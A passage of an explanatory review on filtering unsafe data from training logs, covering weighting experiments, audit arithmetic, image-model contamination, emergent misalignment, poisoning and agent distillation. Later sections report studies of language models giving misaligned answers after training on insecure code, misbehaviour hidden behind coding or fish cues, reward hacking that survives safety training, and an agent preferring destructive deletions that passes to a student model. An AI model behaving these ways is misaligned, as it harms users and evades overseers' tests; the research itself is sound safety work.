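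Removal and weighting can also work in sequence. Haroon and Fleming tested a second stage on data that had already passed their certificate. It draws the remaining trajectories with probability proportional to

exp(clip(z, −κ, κ))

where z is the trajectory's return, measured in standard deviations from the average of the selection, and κ limits how far the weights can spread. They tried three values of κ, along with a simpler rule that keeps the half with the highest returns. On selections that really were within the 25% limit on unsafe trajectories, the resulting clones met the cost budget in 39 of 40 combinations. On HalfCheetah, weighting raised the reward from 2,104 to 2,271 at almost no cost.

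Only the keep-half rule failed, on CarRun, where the weighted versions were safe. So once the worst trajectories had been removed, graded weights were slightly safer than removing more. The certificate does not guarantee this result, because with κ = 1 the weights could in theory raise the unsafe share of the data from 25% to 71%, if all the unsafe trajectories had the highest returns. A HalfCheetah selection that was actually 34% unsafe did lead to a cost of 25 against a budget of 20, but only at κ = 3, the strongest setting.

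### Weighting single steps with exact costs

If a driver runs one red light in a trip of 500 steps, judging each step separately might save the other 499. Haroon and Fleming tested this under ideal conditions, using the simulator's own costs instead of estimates. They calculated the weights for advantage-weighted regression, the method described earlier that gives each step an exponential weight. One version used the exact cost at each step, and the other used the exact total of future costs, with later costs counting for slightly less.

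The table compares the average costs of the resulting policies with those of three others. One of the three was also trained by weighting steps, but with the safety value that Haroon and Fleming's network learned from clip comparisons. The budget is 20 for the first five tasks and 25 for the rest.

| Task | Clone of everything | Steps weighted by exact cost | Steps weighted by exact future cost | Steps weighted by learned value | Clone of safe episodes |
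|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 106 | 235 | 297 | 0 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 24 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| Ant | 175 | 169 | 251 | 0 | 6 |
| Hopper | 131 | 85 | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| Swimmer | 92 | 19 | 56 | 1 | 37 |
| CarGoal1 | 22 | 23 | 19 | 14 | 9 |
| CarGoal2 | 38 | 38 | 36 | 29 | 16 |
| PointGoal1 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 22 | 13 |
| PointGoal2 | 77 | 84 | 74 | 50 | 21 |
| **Within budget** | **2 of 9** | **2 of 9** | **1 of 9** | **7 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

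Weighting steps by their exact costs kept no more tasks within budget than cloning everything, while cloning only the safe episodes kept eight of nine within budget. When Haroon and Fleming applied step weights on top of the policy cloned from safe episodes, the policy went over budget on five of the seven tasks where it had been safe.

Their explanation is that avoiding danger takes a series of coordinated actions, and weighting steps individually breaks up that series. A driver who stops at a red light usually starts slowing down well before it. If the weights favour some of those steps over others, the clone may learn to brake at the line without learning to slow down beforehand.

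The success of the learned value is harder to explain. Haroon and Fleming suggest that it helps by spreading each violation over the surrounding states. An exact step cost is zero until the violation happens, whereas the learned value falls steadily as a violation approaches. But exact future costs also give advance warning, and they did worst. Part of the learned value's success came from policies that did very little. Compared with cloning everything, reward fell from 2,596 to 544 on HalfCheetah, from 993 to 76 on Hopper, and from 120 to 15 on Swimmer.

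Step weights also did better with more information about actions. In another test, Haroon and Fleming used exact future costs to train a model to compare the likely results of different actions in the same state. Weights based on this model met the budget on five of nine tasks. On CarGoal1, where the budget was 25, the policy trained with these weights earned a reward of 17.3 at a cost of 19, while the clone of safe episodes earned 10.1 at a cost of 9. An operator who wanted the most reward within the budget would prefer the step weights.

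Haroon and Fleming had predicted in writing that no temperature or weight limit they planned to try would bring step weighting within budget on the three hardest navigation tasks. They were right about CarGoal2 and PointGoal2 but wrong about PointGoal1. There, lowering the temperature from 3 to 0.3 and then 0.1 reduced the cost from 30.5 to 22.1 and 16.4, and the reward from 17.5 to 14.3 and 10.8. Their episode filter had a lower cost on this task, 8.8, but a reward of only 7.5. Their paper also claims that no step-level method had changed the results on PointGoal1, which contradicts these figures.

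The corridor proof compares limited weights on single steps with the deletion of whole episodes, so it changes both the method and the scale at once. Deleting only the risky steps from the corridor would also produce a perfectly safe clone, because every remaining step would be safe. The proof is a good argument for deletion over weighting, but it doesn't show that deleting whole episodes is better than deleting single steps.

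### Safe segments do not make a safe policy

The baseline BC-Safe-Seg applies deletion on a smaller scale in realistic tasks. It cuts each trajectory into short segments, uses correct labels to delete the unsafe ones, and clones the rest. In Haroon and Fleming's tests, it stayed within budget on only two of fifteen tasks, compared with twelve for cloning safe episodes. On all ten navigation tasks, its average cost was higher than that of cloning everything, although several of the differences were small.

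The corridor doesn't show why this can happen, which is that an action can lead to a violation later. A driver who accelerates towards a red light has not yet broken a rule, so the segment filter keeps the acceleration and deletes what follows. The clone learns the dangerous approach but has no examples of how drivers got out of the junction. Removing the whole trip would have deleted both. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, a clone of safe segments also went well over budget on average.

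Scoring a whole episode by its worst moment is another way to give single steps more influence, and it also did poorly. When Haroon and Fleming scored each trajectory by its lowest state value instead of the average, the number of tasks within budget fell from eight of nine to four, and on HalfCheetah the cost rose from 1 to 454. One violation is enough to make a trajectory unsafe, so the lowest value would be the right measure if the network's estimates were all accurate. When they contain errors, the lowest value in a long trajectory is often just the largest error. Using the tenth percentile, which ignores the most extreme values, brought the number of tasks within budget back to eight.

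Single-step scores were unreliable. When two copies of the network were trained from different starting points, the 1% of steps they scored as best overlapped by between 39% and 92%. The overlap was even lower for networks trained on the exact future cost of every step. But the amount of overlap did not predict which policies would be safe. Swimmer had nearly the highest overlap of any task, yet the clone trained on its filtered episodes had the highest cost relative to the budget among the nine tasks.

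SafeMIL learns a cost for each step from labels on groups of trajectories. On the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues compared the scales, however, working with single steps and with whole trajectories gave similar results. Two tasks are weak evidence against nine, but the result fits the table above, where step weights did far better with a learned value than with exact costs. The case for judging whole episodes is therefore strongest when the only step-level information is the moment at which a violation was recorded.

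## When unsafe behaviour is rare

In the fifteen benchmark tasks where filters did well, between 48 and 91% of the trajectories are unsafe. In a real driving log, the figure might be one in a thousand, which would make it harder to find unsafe trips and to prove that a filter has removed them.

Suppose a log of 100,000 trips contains 100 unsafe ones. A detector flags 95% of the unsafe trips (its recall) and 5% of the safe ones (its false-alarm rate). Deleting everything it flags removes 95 unsafe trips and 4,995 safe ones, and leaves five unsafe trips in the log. Fewer than 2% of the deleted trips are unsafe. If half of the trips in the log were unsafe, the same detector would flag 47,500 unsafe trips and 2,500 safe ones, so 95% of the deleted trips would be unsafe.

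Deleting the flagged trips still cuts the contamination rate from 0.1% to about 0.005%. A learner could spare 5% of the safe trips if they were chosen at random, but a detector's mistakes are seldom random. If it flags anything unusual, the 4,995 safe trips it flags will include most of the skids and emergency stops. For even half of the deletions to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. People could instead review the flagged trips and restore the safe ones. That takes 5,090 reviews rather than 100,000, but the five unsafe trips that the detector missed would stay in the dataset.

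Rarity also leaves few unsafe examples to train a detector on. A random sample of 200 trips from this log, the number that Haroon and Fleming use, would have an 82% chance of containing no unsafe trips. Finding ten unsafe trips would require labelling about 10,000. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) treat the rarity of dangerous events among the huge number of situations a car can meet as a central obstacle to making deep learning safe enough for driving.

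Even the contamination rate is hard to measure. The detector flags 5.09% of the log, about 50 times the true rate. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this:

contamination = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (5.09% − 5%) / (95% − 5%), or 0.1%. But if the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate is negative.

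Real classifiers differ by much more than that. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million images. Three flagged 1.2%, 1.7% and 2.4%, and the fourth flagged 12.8%. An operator who deleted every flagged image would have removed between about 96,000 and about a million, depending on the classifier. Some of this gap comes from different definitions of "unsafe", and better accuracy would not remove that part.

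### Reckless acts that usually end well

Many logs record whether a trip caused harm but not whether the driving was reckless. Suppose that overtaking on a blind bend causes a crash once in 50 times, and that 500 of the 100,000 trips include it. A filter that deletes every trip with a crash removes about ten of these and leaves about 490 that look like successes. The filtered log then makes overtaking on a blind bend look safe, just as filtering the hospital records did for drug A.

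The filter also deletes trips by careful drivers who were unlucky. If one in 10,000 of the other 99,500 trips ends in a crash, those trips add about ten crashes, so about half of the deleted trips contain no reckless driving.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyse the same problem in policies that take a target return as input, such as Decision Transformer. In their example, an agent has three actions, and each makes up a third of the log. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. Among the trajectories that earned 1, a third are gambles. A policy cloned from those trajectories therefore earns

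(1/3)(−2.5) + (2/3)(1) = −0.17

on average, although every trajectory it learned from earned 1. A larger log does not help, because selecting by return always hides the failed gambles.

They also prove when selection is harmless. With unlimited data, a policy that conditions on a goal can reliably reach it only if

Pr(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, goal reached) = Pr(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1})

Selecting the trajectories that reached the goal must not change how the environment appears to respond to the agent's actions. The crash filter violates this condition, because overtaking on a bend leads to a crash 2% of the time in the full log and never in the filtered one.

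ESPER addresses this problem by scoring each trajectory by the average return of similar behaviour. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help predict the environment's responses, so lucky and unlucky gambles tend to fall in the same cluster. A second model estimates each cluster's average return, and the policy trains with that average as its target. In the gambling task, ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. ESPER also did better at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.99 against 0.80) and at the puzzle game 2048 (0.81 against 0.57).

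The same averaging could work for costs, although Paster and colleagues tested it only on returns. If a crash costs 1,000 and all 500 trips with reckless overtakes fall in one cluster, each of those trips gets an average cost of 20. A filter with a budget of 10 would delete all 500 trips instead of only the ten that crashed. The method needs enough examples of reckless overtaking to estimate the average. If only 50 trips included such an overtake, there would be a 36% chance that none of them crashed, and the cluster's average cost would then be zero.

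Labelling the unsafe act itself is simpler where people can define it in advance. The driving tasks in DSRL assign a cost to speeding even when the car hits nothing, so a speeding driver who gets lucky is not counted as safe. The part of the cost that comes from collisions still depends on luck.

### What an audit costs

An operator who has filtered a log may want evidence that the remaining trips are clean. Suppose someone labels n random trips from the filtered set and finds no unsafe ones. If the contamination rate were above α, the chance of such a clean sample would be less than (1 − α)^n. Setting this chance to δ, the risk of error that the operator will accept, gives

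n = log δ / log(1 − α)

For small α, this is about 2.3/α when δ is 0.1 and 3/α when δ is 0.05.

| Limit on contamination | Labels needed, δ = 0.1 | Labels needed, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 11 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

These are the smallest possible audits because they fail if the sample contains a single unsafe trip. An audit that allows one unsafe trip needs about 3,900 labels for the 0.1% limit at δ = 0.1. The data also has to be much cleaner than the limit to pass reliably. A dataset with 0.05% unsafe trips, half the limit, would pass the 2,302-label audit only 32% of the time. The filtered driving log, with five unsafe trips left among 94,910, would pass 89% of the time.

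Haroon and Fleming draw their 200 labels from the whole dataset, so only about 30 fall in the strictest selection. That is too few to certify a 5% limit, however clean the selection is. Their procedure certified nothing at 5% and almost nothing at 10%. Certifying a 0.1% limit on the same selection would take more than 15,000 labels.

The labels also have to be extremely accurate. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of safe trips as unsafe would report about 23 unsafe trips in a sample of 2,302, and the audit would fail even if every trip were safe. Extra labels cannot reveal a violation that every reviewer overlooks, such as the tailgating described earlier.

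### Testing the finished policy

The same arithmetic applies to a trained policy, with test episodes in place of labels. If n independent episodes contain no violation, the operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Showing at this confidence level that a driving policy's violation rate is below 0.1% per trip therefore takes about 3,000 trips without a violation, in a simulator or on the road.

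*Propensity Inference* (2026) counts how often language models behaved in unsanctioned ways across a range of test environments. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in none of 503 runs in one environment and none of 400 in another. If the runs were independent, its true rates could still be as high as 0.6% and 0.75%.

Observing no unsafe behaviour in one model is also weak evidence that it is safer than a second model. In another environment, Opus 4.5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 359 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4 cases in 827, a rate of about 0.5%. A model with Sonnet's rate would have had an 18% chance of showing no cases in 359 runs.

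The rule of three's bound also applies only to the conditions tested. Opus 4.5 behaved in unsanctioned ways in 14% of its 2,420 runs in one of the other environments. A thousand clean runs on ordinary inputs would not bound the rate of unsafe behaviour on inputs designed to cause trouble, and the effect of rare unsafe data can appear only on those inputs.

### How a small share of unsafe images affects a model

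Friedrich and colleagues varied the share of unsafe data directly by training the same 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image model on seven versions of a set of captioned synthetic images. The LlavaGuard classifier had flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million images as unsafe, in categories such as nudity, violence and self-harm. Some versions left these images out, some repeated them to raise their share, and some used fewer images overall. Each run lasted 100,000 steps of 256 images.

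Every model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to produce unsafe content and 1,000 from safe prompts. The table gives the percentage of outputs that LlavaGuard judged unsafe. The counts of unsafe images include repeats.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | All outputs | Adversarial prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
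| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 26.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

Contamination of 1.2% raised the rate of unsafe outputs by only about 4 percentage points, from 16.6% for the model trained without any flagged images to 20.6%. Friedrich and colleagues call the result a 17-fold amplification, but that figure is the ratio of 20.6% to 1.2% and ignores the 16.6% baseline. The whole increase came from adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, every model stayed near 1%, and the small differences between them follow no pattern. Because nine-tenths of the prompts were adversarial, neither 16.6% nor 20.6% estimates how often the model would produce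 unsafe images in ordinary use.

The 4-point difference does not seem to be an accident of one training run. Friedrich and colleagues trained five copies of each model from different random starting points. The average rate was 17.7% without contamination and 21.8% with it, and every clean copy averaged less than every contaminated one. However, the first row and first column of their table of these results contain the same numbers for both models, so some entries are probably copying errors.

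The unsafe rate rose fastest when unsafe images were rare. Raising their share of the training data from zero to 1.2% added 4 points to the rate, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than 1. A filter that catches only half of the unsafe images may therefore bring less than half of the benefit of removing them all. In a follow-up with 4,000 of the prompts, halving the share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowered the unsafe rate from 20.0% to 18.4%, while removing all the unsafe images lowered it to 15.6%. The 1.6-point drop from halving is only about twice its sampling error, so the exact fraction of the benefit it brings is uncertain.

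Weapons and drugs were the most common kind of unsafe image, at 37.5% of those flagged, but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4 points. Nudity was less common, at 27.9%, but did more harm, accounting for 1.8 points. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, so on this evidence an operator has little reason to leave rare unsafe images in.

### What filtering leaves behind

The case for removal was based on the assumption that a policy will not do things that are absent from its training data. The 16.6% unsafe rate at zero contamination is a counterexample, unless LlavaGuard missed many unsafe images. To check, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the data, and the unsafe rate fell to 13.6%.

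They argue that missed images cannot explain the rest, because at least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. That argument is weak on its own, since their main result is that 1.2% contamination adds 4 points. The retrained model is better evidence, and leaves open only the possibility that all four classifiers miss the same unsafe images.

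Their preferred explanation is that the model combines safe elements into unsafe pictures. A model can learn from harmless images to draw people, knives and red liquid, then put them together when prompted for violence. Results also vary between attempts at the same prompt. When they ran each of 256 prompts 16 times on the clean model, 57% never produced an unsafe image, 2% always did, and the rest did on only some attempts.

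The floor also depends on other parts of the system. It rose to 23.1% when the training data was 1.5 million real photographs, again excluding any that LlavaGuard flagged. It fell to 9.6% when Friedrich and colleagues replaced the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the image model, with one trained to suppress unsafe meanings. The original floor also ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on which of the four classifiers was used.

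Later training can undo much of the benefit of removing rare unsafe data before the main training run, so operators cannot assume that the benefit will last. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers judged safe. The clean model's unsafe rate rose by 8.7 points to 25.3%, while that of the model with 1.2% contamination rose by 6.0 points to 26.6%. The gap between them shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the images more realistic, which raises the measured unsafe rate even when the new data is harmless.

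### Proportion or count

Two comparisons in the table suggest that the share of unsafe images matters more than their number. Cutting the number from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping the share at 1.2% did not lower the unsafe rate. When the number stayed at 96,000 but the share rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, the unsafe rate increased from 20.6% to 26.2%.

These comparisons don't account for how often the model sees unsafe images. Every run processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats, so the model saw unsafe images about 310,000 times with any dataset in which they made up 1.2%. In the smaller dataset with a 9.6% share, each unsafe image came up about 26 times instead of three. The number of times the model saw unsafe images therefore rose with their share.

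To try to separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from that of the total number seen, Friedrich and colleagues trained the model with 0.6% contamination for twice as long. Its unsafe rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, although it had seen about as many unsafe images as the 1.2% model, whose rate was 20.0%. This suggests that the share matters more than the number, but the evidence is one training run and a small difference. They limit their claim to models trained for a fixed number of steps.

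A language-model experiment has the same limitation. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sets of 50, 100 or 200 examples with different shares of harmful answers, then measured how far each model's parameters had moved in the direction typical of purely harmful training. The share of harmful examples explained 92 to 97% of the variation in this measure, and the number of harmful examples explained 61 to 76%. Every run again had the same number of steps, so a larger share also meant more exposure to harmful examples. The main measure describes the models' parameters rather than their behaviour, although Bao and colleagues report that it rises with the success rate of attacks.

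When someone plants bad examples deliberately, their number can matter more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Anthropic, which took part in the research, cautions that the study tested simple, low-stakes behaviour and that more harmful behaviour may not follow the same pattern.

The formula for the ideal clone suggests how both findings could be right. Extra safe trips dilute the unsafe ones only in states that safe drivers also reach. In other states, the share of unsafe trips in the log makes no difference, as long as the clone has enough examples to learn from. Safe data may dilute ordinary unsafe images because they resemble safe images and have similar captions, but an attacker could prevent this by giving the bad examples a feature that the clean data lacks.

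*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data need not dilute behaviour tied to such a feature, although the model still needed a minimum number of bad examples to learn it. The paper also collects earlier results in which clean data had no effect, weakened the bad behaviour or limited it to when a particular cue was present. No single rule about the share or number of bad examples covers all these cases.

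A model's limited capacity is another reason why the share of the data can matter. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Once their share passed about 30%, it began to learn them quickly. Gu and colleagues explain that a small model reduces its total loss most by using its capacity for the more common text. Larger models started learning the biographies at lower shares.

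Model capacity probably does not explain the image results. Unsafe images had an effect even when they made up only 1.2% of the data, and a model three times as large had nearly the same unsafe rates as the smaller one, at 16.3% without contamination and 19.7% with it. A model has to store biographies one by one as separate facts, whereas unsafe images share most of their visual features with safe ones.

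An operator who doesn't know whether a particular harm depends on the share of unsafe trips or on their number has to limit both, and limiting the number takes far more labelling. In a log of 10 million trips, a contamination rate of 0.1% still allows 10,000 unsafe ones. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 100 remain, the operator would have to label about 230,000 randomly chosen trips and find none unsafe.

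## When unsafe behaviour is mixed with good behaviour

Adding safe trips to a log lowers the share of unsafe ones, but it may only limit where the unsafe behaviour appears. Suppose that the 50 drivers who ran the light were all driving at night and the other 950 were all driving by day. If the recorded state includes the time, the part of the loss that concerns the junction is

− 950 log π(stop | day) − 50 log π(go | night)

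This has the same form as the loss for labelled data, although nobody added a label. The ideal clone always stops by day and always runs the light at night. An operator who tests it only by day will find no violations. Another 10,000 daytime trips would cut the contamination rate from 5% to below 0.5% without changing what the clone does at night. Adding 50 night trips in which the driver stopped would halve the violation rate at night.

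Deletion may also leave traces of reckless driving in the data. Even if a filter catches every trip with a red-light violation, the reckless drivers' other trips stay in the log, and these drivers probably also differ from careful ones in ways that no filter looks for. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from language models.

### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also starts behaving badly in many other ways. Dubiński and colleagues describe how, after Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in unrelated conversations.

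*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same spread in GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, so the examples a reviewer is most likely to miss were at least as harmful as the rest. Part of this difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

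To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activations into millions of components and looked for those that had become more active. One, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Becoming more like a malicious character makes the bad training answers more likely, but it also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

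Mixing in enough good data seemed to prevent misaligned answers, but the bad examples still changed the model. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples each, with different proportions of good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared only when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. However, the toxic persona component was already noticeably more active when 5% of the examples were bad, even though the tests found no misaligned answers at that level.

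### Mixing insecure code with conversation

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether good data removes the misalignment or hides it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and trained three copies of each model on every mixture. They asked each copy eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. Finally, they repeated the questions with a coding-style prompt, which asked for the answer as a Python string without mentioning harm or security.

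| Model | Ordinary questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures are the share of misaligned answers. Before the extra training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the coding-style prompt, so the prompt alone did not cause the misbehaviour. Even after training on a mixture with 5% insecure code, the model gave some misaligned answers when asked for a Python string.

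Dilution can't explain the low rates of misaligned answers to ordinary questions, because those answers almost disappeared even when 90% of the data was insecure code and the rest was good conversations. With the coding-style prompt, GPT-4o's rate also depended little on the proportions, rising by less than three points between 20% and 90% insecure code. The driving clone behaves similarly, since every night trip in its log is unsafe, however many daytime trips the log contains. The insecure examples likewise probably supplied nearly all the code in every mixture.

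This may also be why Wang and colleagues found misaligned answers in models trained on 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues found almost none at 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code written for the same kinds of request, so the request did not predict which kind of code would follow. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different questions and graders. Wang and colleagues also tested their models only on general questions, so their results do not show how those models would answer coding-style prompts.

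Other cues related to code had the same effect, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, both with insecure code and with bad advice about computer security. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner.

The averages hide differences between questions. On some, misaligned answers with the coding-style prompt were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies at three of the shares to check whether this was due to chance, and the uncertainty ranges at the peak and the low point did not overlap. Reducing the amount of bad data can therefore make misaligned answers to a particular question more common.

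### The recipe experiment

Conversations and code look very different, which might make them unusually easy for a model to separate. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a training set entirely from recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was safe. The poisonous recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the set.

The researchers asked the trained models the usual eight questions and a version of each that mentioned fish or the sea. GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

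This evidence is weaker than the results with code. With 100 answers per question, each of the two rates probably represents fewer than ten bad answers. Mixing also confined the misbehaviour to fish less completely in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions at any share of poisonous recipes, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%, and more at 30%.

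### How contrast creates a cue

Training can reduce the loss on bad examples by changing the model's behaviour everywhere or only where a cue is present. A simple calculation shows how good examples affect the balance. Let a model's tendency to misbehave be

b + cx

where x is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 otherwise. The number b is the general tendency, and c is the extra tendency that the cue adds. If every bad example contains the cue, fitting them requires b + c = 1. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this. If training also prefers small changes and makes b² + c² as small as possible, it settles on b = c = 0.5. The model then has a tendency of 1 with the cue and 0.5 without it, so ordinary tests detect the problem.

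Good examples without the cue add the requirement that b = 0, so c must be 1. The tendency falls from 0.5 to 0 on ordinary prompts but remains at 1 when the cue is present. Good examples that contain the cue conflict directly with the bad ones, so training produces a compromise between them, as it does when some night drivers stop and others do not.

Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model based on the same idea, in which contrast with clean examples shows which feature goes with the bad behaviour. They also found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. They treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis because it doesn't explain some of their results.

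The calculation leaves out how broad the misbehaviour is. A model that only wrote insecure code in response to coding prompts would be a narrow problem, but the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained gave harmful advice and extreme opinions on unrelated subjects when a prompt contained coding cues. The good data limited when the models misbehaved but not the kinds of misbehaviour. Some of this dependence on coding cues appears even without good data in the mix. Dubiński and colleagues cite the original work on GPT-4o, in which coding cues raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65% after training on insecure code alone.

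The balance between general and cue-specific changes also depends on the training method. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters, and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank fine-tuning has little capacity, so it takes the shortcut of making the model generally malicious, while full fine-tuning can teach it to write insecure code without that broader change.

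Full fine-tuning gave no such protection against openly bad medical advice, which made about a fifth to a quarter of the model's answers misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model away from the malicious persona during that training, the rate rose from about 24% to 50%, so suppressing one internal component does not always help. All these results come from one family of models, and some rest on a single training run.

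### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers bad data after training can train the model further on good data. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on 120 correct health answers instead reduced them to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour remained above its original level even after about 720 examples. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another subject may mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

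In a larger version of this experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 0.1% of the time. With a coding-style prompt, the rate was 0.41%, or roughly ten of 2,400 answers. In the copy they examined most closely, the misaligned answers came from only two of the eight questions.

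That is much lower than the 22.3% in the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code. If the first stage used the standard set of 6,000 insecure examples, they made up more than a third of all the retrained model's training data, yet it misbehaved far less often. For GPT-4o, good data therefore seems to work much better after the bad data than alongside it. During mixed training, the insecure examples keep reinforcing the link between code and misbehaviour, while a later stage of good conversation does not reinforce it. The two experiments also differed in other training settings, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

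Some misalignment also remained in models other than GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues report that the coding-style prompt still produced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 after 10,000 good examples, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000.

They also cite a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking. The training used chat-like prompts and reduced misalignment to zero on tests with similar prompts. But when the models worked as agents, up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some tests. Later training probably works best in the situations it covers, so a developer who wants to repair an agent needs good examples of an agent at work.

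### Deleting visible harm from an agent's logs

Companies often train a small, cheap model (the student) on the logs of a more capable one (the teacher), a process called distillation. If the teacher has an unsafe habit, the obvious precaution is to delete every episode that shows it.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this precaution on an agent that tended to choose destructive actions, such as deleting a file when archiving it would have been enough. They recorded the agent on tasks that did not call for deletion, then filtered out every episode that contained a destructive command or any of a long list of related words. They trained the student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only on the remaining episodes, although its prompts still listed the destructive tools as available.

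Dang and colleagues then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, up from 1.2% before training. In a second test, the student could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Destructive action first, single reply | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
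|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of an agent trained on unrelated harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of an agent that favoured reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the biased agent | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls in the second and third rows show that part of the headline figure did not come from the teacher's bias. The logs contained short plans that went straight to an action, and a student that learns to act at once will sometimes choose a destructive action first. When the students could look around before acting, both controls returned almost to the original rate of destructive first actions. The biased agent's student remained 20 points above the control whose teacher favoured reversible actions, and that gap is the best estimate of how much of the bias passed through the filter.

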